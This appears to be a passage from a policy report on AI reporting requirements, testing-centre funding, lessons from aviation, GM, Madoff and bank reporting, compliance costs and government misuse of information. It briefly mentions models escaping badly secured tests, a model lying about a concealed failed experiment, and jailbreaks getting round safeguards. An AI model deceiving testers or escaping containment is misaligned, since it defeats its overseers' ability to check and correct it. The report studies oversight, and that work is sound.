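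The estimate is careful but probably low. It includes less than $6 million for computing power, which may not be enough when testers have to run agents many times on long tasks. The salary is about a third of the median pay for an Anthropic engineer, though IFP accepts that senior researchers would need more. The Action Plan also didn't include a system of compulsory confidential reports. If Congress created one, the centre would need more staff to receive and analyse the reports, and more secure storage. IFP now describes $84 million as a minimum.

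IFP also priced a "limited" version of the centre at $26 million. This version could run basic tests and write baseline standards but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June would authorise $20 million a year through 2032 and cap the number of technical experts the centre could hire. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. Congress would also have to appropriate any authorised money separately.

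Few people seem to oppose a larger budget in principle. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has recommended $50 million to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Obernolte in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported.

Agencies can't train staff quickly even with more money, so Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency. The government would have to give them security clearances beforehand and check which companies they had worked for or owned shares in. Otherwise, it might spend the first weeks of a crisis on background checks, or show one developer's secrets to a shareholder in another.

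### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House about reports that officials had told the testing centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, according to Senator Budd's office (2026). NIST lists several publications from the centre since then, including an assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, practices for responding to incidents, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. But the assessments of named models that it lists from 2026 are all of Chinese systems, so Americans can't read their government's view of the models that most of them use.

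Agencies can have good reasons to keep some findings secret. CSET thinks the government may want to stay vague about new capabilities for a while to give policymakers time to respond. But it warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust between countries, and says that publishing even fairly sensitive findings would help people outside government prepare.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether an agency is competent or independent. Critics told ABC News that the centre's findings might be altered or toned down to please the technology industry now that its staff informally report to the White House. Others thought the closer relationship could bring the centre more influence and money. Outsiders could more easily judge who is right if the centre published its findings on American models, because other experts could then compare them with the companies' results and with tests they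 run themselves on released models.

Agencies could borrow a workable compromise from software security, where researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the software's maker first and publish later, often after 90 days. An agency could keep the finding in the water report secret while utilities repaired their systems, then publish what the model could do and how officials had responded, but not how to carry out the attack. Some information, such as a method for making a dangerous virus, should stay secret for much longer. But if publication were the default after a fixed period, officials who wanted more time would have to explain why, at least to a congressional committee that could read the full report.

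## Did reporting help governments act earlier in other industries?

American agencies have collected safety reports and tips from other industries for decades, so there is a record of what they did with them. Four cases help test Winter and Bullock's claim that governments respond better when they know more: pilots' reports of their own mistakes, a deadly fault in General Motors cars, Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and banks' reports of suspicious payments. In each case it matters what people reported, whether it arrived in time, who read it, and what officials did next.

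Four chosen cases can't show how often reporting works. Failures also leave better records than successes, because a scandal usually leads to an official inquiry and a prevented plane crash does not.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

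The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to pay for a national reporting system but asked NASA to run it. Because the FAA punishes pilots who break its rules, it reasoned that people would report more if a separate agency kept their names secret, according to FAA guidance quoted by NASA. The system opened in April 1976. A NASA analyst reads each report and removes anything that could identify the sender. The FAA generally can't use the report to punish the sender, and a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This immunity doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

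The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. When analysts see a serious hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. They have sent more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 they sent 36, including 13 about airports and eight about air traffic control. Pilots' reports also contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans unnecessary conversation at critical moments such as landing. They contributed to the equipment that warns crews of an impending collision, too. More recently, the FAA has used pilots' reports to study whether 5G phone networks interfere with the instruments that measure a plane's height.

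The system has done this with few people. Some years ago, InvestigateWest described a team of about ten part-time experts, many of them former pilots and air traffic controllers, who reviewed every report within three days.

This is the most encouraging of the four cases, though most of the evidence comes from NASA, which runs the system. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented, and flying has become safer for many other reasons. Still, the reports have led to specific alerts and rules, and thousands of people a month describe their own errors to NASA, which suggests that they trust it.

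### General Motors' ignition switches

In some General Motors (GM) cars, a driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock the ignition key out of position while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the power steering and power brakes failed, and the airbags wouldn't inflate in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million. The defect caused at least 124 deaths, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations*.

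The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had held information about the problem since 2003. In 2000, Congress had authorised the agency to collect early-warning data from carmakers, which is the kind of system advocates of AI reporting want. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2015) explains why the system didn't work.

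In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash concluded that the key had probably slipped and disabled the airbags. The trooper had found five complaints on NHTSA's website about the ignition switching off on the road in the same model. GM sent the trooper's report to NHTSA that June. Two NHTSA employees reviewed it, and neither noted the link between the ignition and the airbags. NHTSA's crash investigators had also suggested the switch as a possible cause, but the office that looks for defects told auditors that its staff never reviewed the investigators' report.

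That November, a NHTSA panel considered a proposal to investigate airbag failures in two GM models. The proposal listed 29 crashes and four deaths. A senior official had urged the office to "jump on" the problem, but the panel declined to investigate, partly because its members misunderstood when the airbags should inflate. The panel asked for someone to keep watching for new cases, but the employee assigned to do so left in 2008 and nobody replaced them.

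The auditors found problems at almost every step. In 2014, one person screened about 330 complaints a day in half of their working time, which left about 44 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day. Three of the specialists who handled airbag complaints had no training in airbags. Carmakers had to sort faults in vehicles with more than 15,000 parts into 24 broad categories, and GM filed similar accounts of the switch problem under "Engine and Engine Cooling" and "Electrical". In 2012, GM started sending most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's analysis software couldn't read, and staff didn't notice until after the recall.

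The defect is easier to see in hindsight. GM submitted about 15,600 technical reports on the recalled vehicles, but many concerned other faults. An airbag investigator told the panel that the recalled vehicles drew complaints about airbag failures at a similar rate to comparable cars. The auditors didn't examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew, so the company may deserve more of the blame than their findings suggest.

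NHTSA had little chance of catching a carmaker that held information back. It had never used its power to inspect carmakers' records, and relied on what the head of its defects office called the "honor system". One manufacturer left about 1,700 claims of death and injury out of its reports to the agency. NHTSA staff had asked the company about inconsistencies by early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omissions in October 2014.

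NHTSA therefore had enough information to start investigating about seven years before the recall. It mainly lacked staff with the time and training to understand that information.

### Sixteen years of warnings about Madoff

Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays existing investors with money from new ones. It had grown to many billions of dollars by the time he confessed in December 2008. The SEC, the securities regulator, had received six substantive complaints about him since 1992, its inspector general told the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009). In 2003, a respected hedge fund manager pointed out that nobody else could reproduce Madoff's results. A 2005 complaint titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" listed about 30 warning signs.

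The SEC received six complaints about Madoff in 16 years, a manageable number. It carried out three examinations and two investigations, and its staff repeatedly caught Madoff in contradictions, but they asked him to explain and accepted his answers.

SEC staff never confirmed with an independent party that Madoff had made the trades he claimed. In 1992 they wanted records from the company that tracks who owns American shares, but they got them from Madoff instead of the company. A later team drafted a letter requesting independent trading data but didn't send it, because the data would have taken too long to review. Another team asked a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use, and it replied that his account had shown no activity in the period they asked about. The official who received this reply didn't follow up.

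Kotz found no evidence of bribery or of interference by senior officials. The teams were inexperienced and had planned poorly. Two SEC offices once ran nearly identical examinations at the same time, and one learned about the other's from Madoff. Private firms with no legal power to demand his records looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest.

The examinations also did some harm, because Madoff mentioned them to reassure hesitant investors. A government that tests an AI model and misses a dangerous ability could similarly make the model's customers too confident.

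### Banks that report too much

American banks, casinos and other financial businesses must tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) about transactions they suspect involve crime. They filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025 (about 13,000 a day), up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

Nobody knows how many of these reports turn out to be useful. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (GAO, 2022) that law enforcement agencies mostly don't record how they use them. FinCEN therefore can't tell banks which reports are worth writing. There are some partial figures:

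- Of the investigations that the tax agency's criminal division opened in fiscal 2025, 11.7% began with a report from the system, usually a suspicious activity report.
- FinCEN linked 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations of complex financial crime, and 15.1% of those of international terrorism, to suspicious activity reports or reports of large cash payments.
- In a 2018 study by a banking lobby, Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a median of 4% of large banks' suspicious activity reports led investigators to contact the bank. The lobby wants lighter rules, and investigators can also use a report without contacting anyone.

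These numbers make sense if the system works mainly as an archive. Investigators search the database once they have a suspect, and they often find something helpful. Agencies ran more than 63.9 million searches in 2025. But relatively few reports start a case, and sources told BuzzFeed News that most are never read. A government worried about frontier AI mostly needs early warning, which this system provides less often than help with known crimes.

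The best-known explanation for the flood of reports comes from *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006), which models a bank that can't be sure which transactions are criminal. The government fines the bank if it fails to report a customer who turns out to be laundering money, but not if it reports an honest customer.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten of every 1,000 transactions at a bank are money laundering. The bank's checks flag nine of those ten, along with 99 of the 990 honest ones. If the bank reports only the 108 flagged transactions, an investigator who picks a report at random has a one in 12 chance of finding money laundering. If it reports all 1,000, the chance falls to one in 100, which is no better than having no reports.

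The bank reports everything only if the fine is large enough. Suppose each report costs $100 to write, and the government eventually catches 5% of the launderers the bank doesn't report. An unflagged transaction has a one in 892 chance of being laundering. If the fine is $1 million, not reporting that transaction costs the bank $56 on average, which is less than the cost of a report, so the bank doesn't report it. If the fine is $5 million, not reporting it costs $280 on average, so the bank reports everything. The bank would report flagged transactions even with the smaller fine, because not reporting one would cost it more than $4,000 on average.

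Takáts proposes lower fines, a fee for each report, and a safe harbour for banks with a good reporting record. In his model, fines should also fall as a crime becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate it harder. That makes banks more likely to be fined and more tempted to report everything.

The American evidence was consistent with his theory. Fines and reports rose steeply in the early 2000s, while money laundering prosecutions fell after peaking in 1999. But federal agents had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001, which could explain part of the decline. Evidence from Europe is mixed, and suggests that pressure to report doesn't always make reports less informative. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections made Italian banks file more reports,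 and not only low-quality ones. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reports increased and became less informative in most countries, but that Dutch banks sent fewer and better ones.

FinCEN also runs a much smaller programme that asks foreign governments to help stop payments when criminals trick someone into sending money abroad. In fiscal 2025 it handled 392 referrals involving $362.6 million, and its partners froze half of the money. FinCEN can get quick results when a report is specific and the recipient knows what to do. In April 2026, it proposed letting banks concentrate on their riskiest business. Treasury officials complained that the existing system too often judges success by the volume of paperwork, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*.

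### What made the difference?

The table compares the cases on five conditions that could make reporting useful.

| Condition | Pilots | GM | Madoff | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient that reporters trust | Yes, NASA can't punish them | Doubtful, since NHTSA can require a recall | Enough for people to keep writing | Partly, since FinCEN also fines banks |
| Protection for the reporter | Limited immunity | Little for the carmaker | One informant stayed anonymous | Protection from customers' lawsuits |
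| Manageable volume | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Skilled readers | Yes | Too few | No | Varies by agency |
| Power to act | Yes, through the FAA | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Skilled readers of reports seem to matter most. The aviation system had them, while NHTSA and the SEC missed warnings that a state trooper and several investment firms understood. A manageable number of reports helps skilled readers but can't replace them, as the Madoff case shows. Trust and protection mainly affect whether people send reports and how honest those reports are. NHTSA and the SEC offered little of either and still had plenty of information, though they might have received more if people had felt safe reporting.

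Every government body involved in these cases either had the power to act or could alert one that did. The cases therefore can't show how well reporting works without that power. This is a problem when applying them to frontier AI, where American officials often lack clear authority to act.

The four cases support a weaker version of Winter and Bullock's claim. Information gave officials the chance to act years earlier, but in two of the cases they did not take it.

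### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

Keeping the volume of reports manageable should be the easiest condition for an AI agency to meet, because there are so few frontier developers. A developer can also attach a full transcript of what its AI model did. This weakens an important assumption in Takáts's model, that a bank can't explain in a short report how suspicious it is of a transaction. Broad rules on near misses could still produce too many reports if the penalties were badly set. A fine large enough to make a company report a model's failed escape attempt might also make it report every odd result its testers saw.

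Officials can also end up with too many reports if they don't update a threshold. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a limit that the Treasury set in 1972 and has never adjusted for inflation. Law enforcement agencies looked at only about 5.4% of these reports between 2014 and 2023, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). Adjusting the limit for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90%. Legislators need to review both cash and compute thresholds regularly, because inflation makes the cash rule cover more transactions every year, while the compute thresholds in state AI laws cover less over time.

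People who can interpret the reports will be harder to find in AI than in aviation. A pilot who retired five years ago still understands most of what happens in a cockpit today, but a researcher who left an AI company two years ago may not understand its newest models. An AI agency would need to keep hiring people with recent experience, or send its staff to work inside the companies for a while. It would also have to work faster than NHTSA, whose specialists told the auditors they relied less on carmakers' quarterly data because it was out of date. California's summaries of risks from internal models are usually quarterly too.

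The American testing centre could be a reasonable counterpart to NASA, because it has technical staff and can't fine anyone. But some of its senior officials are due to move to the White House, and a developer might be less candid with an office so close to people who can take its models off the market. Removing names from reports would also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots, because there are many thousands of pilots and far fewer AI companies.

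The Madoff case suggests that an AI agency should check important claims with someone other than the company. It could ask a cloud provider how much computing power a developer had rented, or ask the victim of a break-in for its own records. There may be no outside record of a test that a company ran on its own computers. Inspectors would then need direct access to the logs, not just the developer's summary.

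AI incidents may also be too few and too varied for the statistical methods that regulators use on cars. Officials would have to investigate serious ones individually, as air crash investigators do. This could prevent some repeated failures, such as agents escaping from badly secured tests. But the TWA crew made a mistake that another crew had already survived, whereas a new kind of model could fail in a way that no earlier model had, leaving no report to learn from.

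## Are these measures cheap relative to their value?

A reporting system requires money and staff time whether or not officials learn anything from it. Winter and Bullock call reporting requirements "extremely light touch" and say the Commerce Department's proposed 2024 rule would essentially have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months. They also think governments should be willing to spend almost without limit on preparing for transformative AI. They argue that even if there is a 95% chance that the money achieves nothing, a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over.

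To judge either claim, one has to compare the full cost of a measure with how much it improves a government's decisions.

### What is a warning worth?

The value of information is how much a government can expect a decision to improve because of something it learned beforehand. In terms of cost:

*Value of information = expected cost of the best choice without the information − expected cost with it*

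Here is an example with invented numbers. A government thinks there is a 5% chance that the next generation of AI models is dangerous. If it is, and the government does nothing, the harm will cost 1,000. Strict regulation costs 100 and prevents the harm.

With no further information, regulating costs 100 for certain and holding back costs 50 on average (5% of 1,000), so the government should hold back. If it could find out for certain whether the models were dangerous, it would regulate only in the 5% of cases where they were. That would reduce the average cost from 50 to 5, so perfect information is worth 45.

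Real warnings are less reliable. Suppose a reporting system catches 60% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 5% of safe cases. In 10,000 such situations, 500 would be dangerous. The system would warn of 300 of them and give 475 false alarms. The government would regulate 775 times, and 200 disasters would happen without warning, for an average cost of 27.75 per situation.

| What the government has | Average cost | Value of the information |
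|---|---|---|
| No information | 50 | None |
| Perfect information | 5 | 45 |
| Warnings that catch 60% of dangers, with 5% false alarms | 27.75 | 22.25 |
| The same warnings, but it can act on only 30% of them | 43.325 | 6.675 |
| Warnings that catch 60% of dangers, with 30% false alarms | 50 | 0 |

The last system is worthless because fewer than one in ten of its warnings is real. The harm averages about 95 per warning, less than the 100 that regulation costs, so sensible officials would ignore them all. If they regulated after every warning anyway, the average cost would be 51.5, and the country would be better off without the system.

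The example suggests that governments should worry at least as much about using warnings as about collecting them. If the government that can act on only 30% of its warnings, perhaps because it lacks staff or legal powers, doubled that share to 60%, the information would be worth 13.35. Perfect warnings would be worth only slightly more, 13.5, if it still acted on just 30% of them.

Good analysts can also make up for a high rate of false alarms. If they could check each warning at a cost of 2 and find out whether it was real, a system with 30% false alarms would be worth about 26, more than the system with few false alarms and no analysts.

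The dollar value of these measures depends on the size of the disaster. California's SB 53 counts $1 billion of damage as catastrophic. If the 1,000 in the example stands for $1 billion, the better warning system is worth about $22 million for this one decision, or less than $7 million if the government can act on only 30% of warnings. Neither amount would cover the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress wants for the American testing centre. If all the stakes were 100 times larger, even a government that could act on only 30% of warnings would gain about $670 million.

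The result also depends on officials' initial estimate of the danger. If they put the chance at 0.5%, a warning from the better system would raise it to about 6%. Regulation makes sense only above 10%, so they would still do nothing. Bullock writes that the case for preparing is overwhelming for anyone who sees even a small chance of transformative AI. But someone who thinks dangerous AI is very unlikely could reasonably decide that a moderately reliable warning system isn't worth buying, unless it also allowed cheaper responses, such as another round of tests.

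### What would companies pay?

Winter and Bullock describe the 2024 proposed rule accurately for quarters in which a company had nothing new to report and could have said so in an email. A company planning a large training run would have had to do much more than send an email, because officials would have replied with detailed questions. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), the company would also have had to correct an incomplete answer within 14 days and answer requests for clarification within seven days.

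The Commerce Department estimated that companies would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year complying with the rule, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the rule's thresholds. With 15 companies, that averages 333 hours each. With five, it averages 1,000 hours, or about half of one employee's working year. The department had some experience to draw on, because it had sent developers a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, but it didn't explain in the proposal how it arrived at the 5,000 hours.

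CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, replied that the figure "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and also considered the figure too low. Neither offered its own estimate, although some of their members had probably answered the January survey and knew how long it took.

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) checked the official estimate by asking three chatbots to answer as compliance officers. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours per company in the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart concludes that official estimates may be systematically too low, but two of these three are close to the official 333. The article has better evidence that official estimates can be wrong in either direction. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office found one that was too low by as much as $270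 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

This paperwork would be inexpensive even if the estimate of hours were far too low. The median pay of an Anthropic engineer works out to about $268 an hour, so 5,000 hours would cost about $1.3 million. If the work took ten times as many hours, the whole industry would spend about $13 million a year. By comparison, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

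Rougher estimates exist for three other laws. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked chatbots the same kind of question about the RAISE Act. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) summarised SB 53's public costs, and The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what a draft of the Act would cost developers.

| Law | Estimate | Main weakness |
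|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal rule | 5,000 hours a year for all companies | No published method |
| RAISE Act | 1,070 to 2,810 hours per company in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year | Chatbots' guesses about an earlier bill that included audits |
| SB 53 | $1.1 million in the first year, then $2 million a year, for California's Justice Department | No figure for companies |
| EU AI Act | About €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model | Based on a draft from 2023 |

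SB 53's sponsors told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Existing practice is the right baseline, because the law is responsible only for the work it adds. But a safety policy that the attorney general can enforce probably takes more legal work to write than an unenforceable one.

The state's own costs are less certain than the $2 million figure suggests. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) first published that figure for a July version of the bill, which would have sent incident reports to the Justice Department. Legislators later gave that job to the Office of Emergency Services, but the September analysis repeats the old figure and includes no estimate for the Office of Emergency Services, which now has to read the reports.

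For the European estimate, The Future Society assumed that a developer would need five extra people for three to five months to test each model, plus an outside evaluation and documentation. It estimated the total cost at 0.07% of the investment in a model trained with 10^26 operations. This percentage is misleadingly low because the investment includes the full price of chips that the developer could reuse for other models. If the developer rented chips for $140 million instead, the figure would be about 1%.

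Rinehart, who opposed the RAISE Act, estimated that compliance would take 2,810 hours, which would cost about $750,000 at an Anthropic engineer's pay. The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, gave a higher estimate of roughly €1.4 million for the largest model under the European draft. The two laws differ, but neither amount would be a serious burden for a company with revenue of more than $500 million.

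There is no official estimate of what it costs to comply with the EU's final Code of Practice. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that the code's only mention of cost is that managing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". It also cites a German government estimate of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that, but the estimate is for what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage expected big companies to have little trouble with the rules for the most powerful models, with one exception.

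These laws are cheap largely because they apply to so few companies. Rinehart describes a California privacy rule under which a risk assessment would take a business about 120 hours and cost $6,768. If all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to do one, they would spend $354 million in the first year. StateScoop reported that AB 1018, a broader California bill on automated decisions, could have cost state and local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Frontier reporting would no longer be light touch if legislators extended it to every company that uses AI.

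### Costs that the estimates leave out

An estimate in hours treats everyone's time as equally valuable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed the people who would have to contribute to each federal report: those who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them, forecast customers' demand and give legal advice. The testers' time may be the most valuable, because they could otherwise be looking for dangers. If each quarterly report took a testing team a week, the team would lose about 8% of its working year.

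AI may eventually do much of this work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) argues that future systems will be able to perform many compliance tasks cheaply and autonomously. This would weaken the trade-off between safety and innovation. But a company shouldn't rely on a model to report its own deceptive behaviour, so people would still have to check the most important parts. If reports cost little to write, agencies could also receive more than they can read unless they automate some of the reading.

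Companies could save time by reporting less often. The Chamber wanted one report a year, and CCIA suggested one or two. But each report would have had to cover only the company's plans for the next six months. With one report each April, a company that decided in May to start a huge training run in November wouldn't have to mention it until the following April. Two reports a year would mostly close that gap, with half the work of four.

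IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* warned that quarterly reports might miss sudden breakthroughs, and recommended letting the government request extra reports in between. Two routine reports a year, plus a prompt notice when something important changes, might give officials more information than the proposed rule and cost companies less.

Overlapping laws add to the work because, as METR notes, New York is stricter than California on safety frameworks and incident-reporting deadlines. Companies can handle much of this by writing one framework that meets the stricter standard. The states' shared revenue test may also make it easier to comply in both, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

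Some differences remain. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York exempts universities and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state. These exceptions will hardly matter to the largest companies. Conflicting definitions of an incident would be more expensive, because lawyers would have to apply each one while engineers were still working out what had happened. As the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) summarises it, OpenAI's proposal for "reverse federalism" would put the main state laws into a federal statute, which would then override the state versions. SIIA (2024), another trade group, wanted the federal rule to match requirements abroad too.

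Some companies may also go to court. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that requirements to publish information can be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Confidential reports are probably less open to this challenge, but they can still be used as evidence against a company in other cases, which may change what its employees write.

Suppose a tester discovers that a model concealed a failed experiment. In a private note she might write, "It lied to us, and we don't know why." If she expects regulators and opposing lawyers to read the note, she may instead write that the model's account "differed from the experimental record". A colleague who reads that a month later may not realise that anything serious happened. A reporting rule could then leave the company knowing less about its own model, and the government would receive the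 same vague note. It is hard to measure how often this happens, but officials could reduce the risk by asking for logs and test results, which are harder to soften than opinions.

Leaks could cost more than all the paperwork. CCIA objected to sending sensitive answers by email, and asked the bureau to limit what it collected and to state explicitly that the reports were exempt from public records requests. Suppose a government file on how developers protect their model weights has a 1% chance of leaking each year, and a leak would do $1 billion in damage. The expected cost is $10 million a year, more than seven times the cost of the official 5,000 hours. A government that wants to reduce the cost of reporting should probably spend more on security before it tries to shorten the form.

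### Would a 95% chance of waste be acceptable?

Winter and Bullock's argument about waste covers only public money spent on realistic measures that seem likely to do more good than harm. They treat costs to innovation separately. These limits make the argument stronger than it first sounds. Suppose the difference between AI going well and going badly is worth $100 trillion, a little less than a year of the world's economic output. An $84 million programme with a 5% chance of success would pay for itself if success raised the probability of a good outcome by one in 60,000.

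"A thousand times over" is a much bolder claim, because success would have to improve the odds by about 1.7 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from one small programme. A 5% chance of "some positive impact" could mean an improvement that large or just one slightly better briefing.

The argument also assumes that failure costs only money. Suppose a reporting system has a 5% chance of doing $2 billion of good, a 5% chance of doing $2 billion of harm because its contents leak, and a 90% chance of doing nothing. Its expected benefit is zero even before anyone pays for it. Raising the stakes doesn't help, because the possible harm grows too. Winter and Bullock do tell governments to be wary of counterproductive measures, but most of the argument depends on that warning, because a small chance of an enormous benefit justifies a measure only if there isn't a similar chance of enormous harm.

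Officials also can't use the argument to choose between projects. An agency might want both a larger incident database and a team to test unreleased models. If each has a 5% chance of helping with a transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, the argument supports both. But the projects may need the same 20 experts, and extra money can't quickly produce 20 more.

Political support is limited too. Winter and Bullock list "political capital" among the things governments should use almost without limit, but legislators who use their political capital to pass compulsory audits may have none left to secure funding for the people who would read the results. Officials would do better to ask how much each project would improve a specific decision for each expert and vote it requires. In the invented example, adding analysts made a worthless warning system valuable. Hiring another analyst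 is probably a better choice than requiring another report when an agency already receives more than it can read.

### Which measures are cheap?

A duty to publish safety frameworks and release reports is cheap, at least for the companies that already write them. It would be worth having even if officials learned only a little from it.

Advance notice of large training runs is also a small burden. A company knows its plans, can describe them in a few lines and would suffer limited damage if the dates leaked. This is the part of the 2024 rule that came close to requiring only one email every few months.

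Whistleblower protection requires almost no routine work, and the risk to trade secrets is limited if the law covers only disclosures to officials or within the company. Reporting serious incidents should also add little work if "serious incident" is clearly defined, because a responsible company would investigate those events anyway.

Large reporting systems need more evidence that they are worthwhile, because each extra question takes time at both the company and the agency. Bommasani and colleagues mention that reporting fatigue may also be a problem. A government could begin with short notices and add detailed questions about one subject, such as the security of model weights. After a year it should be able to name a decision that the answers improved. If it can't, it should change the questions or drop them before adding more.

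Audits need more proof too. Winter and Bullock themselves call them "not quite as light-touch". The Future Society put an outside evaluation of a 10^26 model at about €410,000, and a full audit of the company might cost several times as much. A large developer could afford that, so price is not the main problem. Finding enough qualified auditors would be harder. They would also need what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls "deep, secure access to non-public information", so each auditor would be another person who could leak the company's secrets. A lenient audit could also leave officials less alert than if there had been no audit.

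The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits, but only from 2030, to give the auditing industry, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called "nascent," time to grow. The final law left the audits out. Once the Illinois audits begin in 2028, other states can see what they cost and whether they find problems that a company's own documents missed. If the first auditors find little beyond minor paperwork errors, they would probably be more useful testing models.

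## Could the information be misused, or delay action that is needed?

Even if a government collects accurate reports cheaply, it could misuse them or fail to act on them. Officials might use what they learn to punish a company they dislike or to take control of the industry. They might also keep asking for more reports while a danger grows, because studying a problem is easier than restricting a powerful company. Libertarians tend to worry about overreach, while people who want strict safety rules tend to worry about delay. Both groups can point to evidence from 2026.

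### Officials with a hammer

Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that regulators with the power to intervene will start to see problems that don't exist. Even honest officials at an AI agency would have reasons to overreact. The reports they receive would mostly be about danger, because people don't file incident reports when a model is useful. They would also be blamed for letting through a model that causes a disaster, whereas few people would ever know what was lost if they blocked a harmless one.

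Winter and Bullock reply that keeping regulators ignorant is a short-sighted way to prevent overregulation. They also point out that reports, whistleblower protection, model testing and better hiring don't let anyone shut a company down. That is true of those measures alone, but American officials who read an alarming report can already use export controls, government contracts and the Defense Production Act. So the objection is strongest if officials misuse those powers more often when they know more.

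### What the government did to Anthropic

The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, had a contract dispute with Anthropic. According to Asterisk, the company refused to drop its guardrails against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the department retaliated, in part by trying to designate it a supply-chain risk. Winter and Bullock think the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. They add that in a real emergency, a president might need to do the same things, such as forcing a company to change a dangerous model.

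The department didn't need any safety reports to do this, because Anthropic had stated its position in the negotiations. So although the dispute is good evidence that a government may abuse its power over AI companies, it is weak evidence that collecting information makes abuse more likely.

The export controls of June 2026 fit the objection better. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of how AI companies report incidents, described them in an October interview. He said that the government found people could get around one model's safeguards, that Anthropic refused to withdraw the model, and that the company was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Michael called such controls an appropriate way to keep companies in line and mentioned Justice Department enforcement as another tool. The Information's *Pentagon’s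 Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* describes the interview as a vow to use these powers against companies that don't cooperate.

An AI developer might reasonably keep quiet about an embarrassing near miss, because the system it is supposed to report through is run by someone who has publicly threatened AI companies. Pilots, by contrast, report their mistakes to NASA because NASA can't punish them.

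The controls were also a poor fit for the problem. According to Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, they barred all foreigners from using the models, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Americans could in theory keep their access, though American criminals could use a jailbreak just as easily as foreign ones. In practice, the order took the models off the market for everyone.

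The government imposed the controls in two hours and took nearly three weeks to lift them. During those weeks, Anthropic had to explain and demonstrate its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests so that the model can refuse them. One piece of information seems to have set off the shutdown, which ended partly because officials then received much fuller information. If they had already understood the classifiers, they might have asked for a repair instead of a shutdown. This gives some support to Winter and Bullock's view that informed governments can be gentler if they want to be. Officials also need milder measures to choose from, as Rasser argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

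### Security agencies in charge of AI policy

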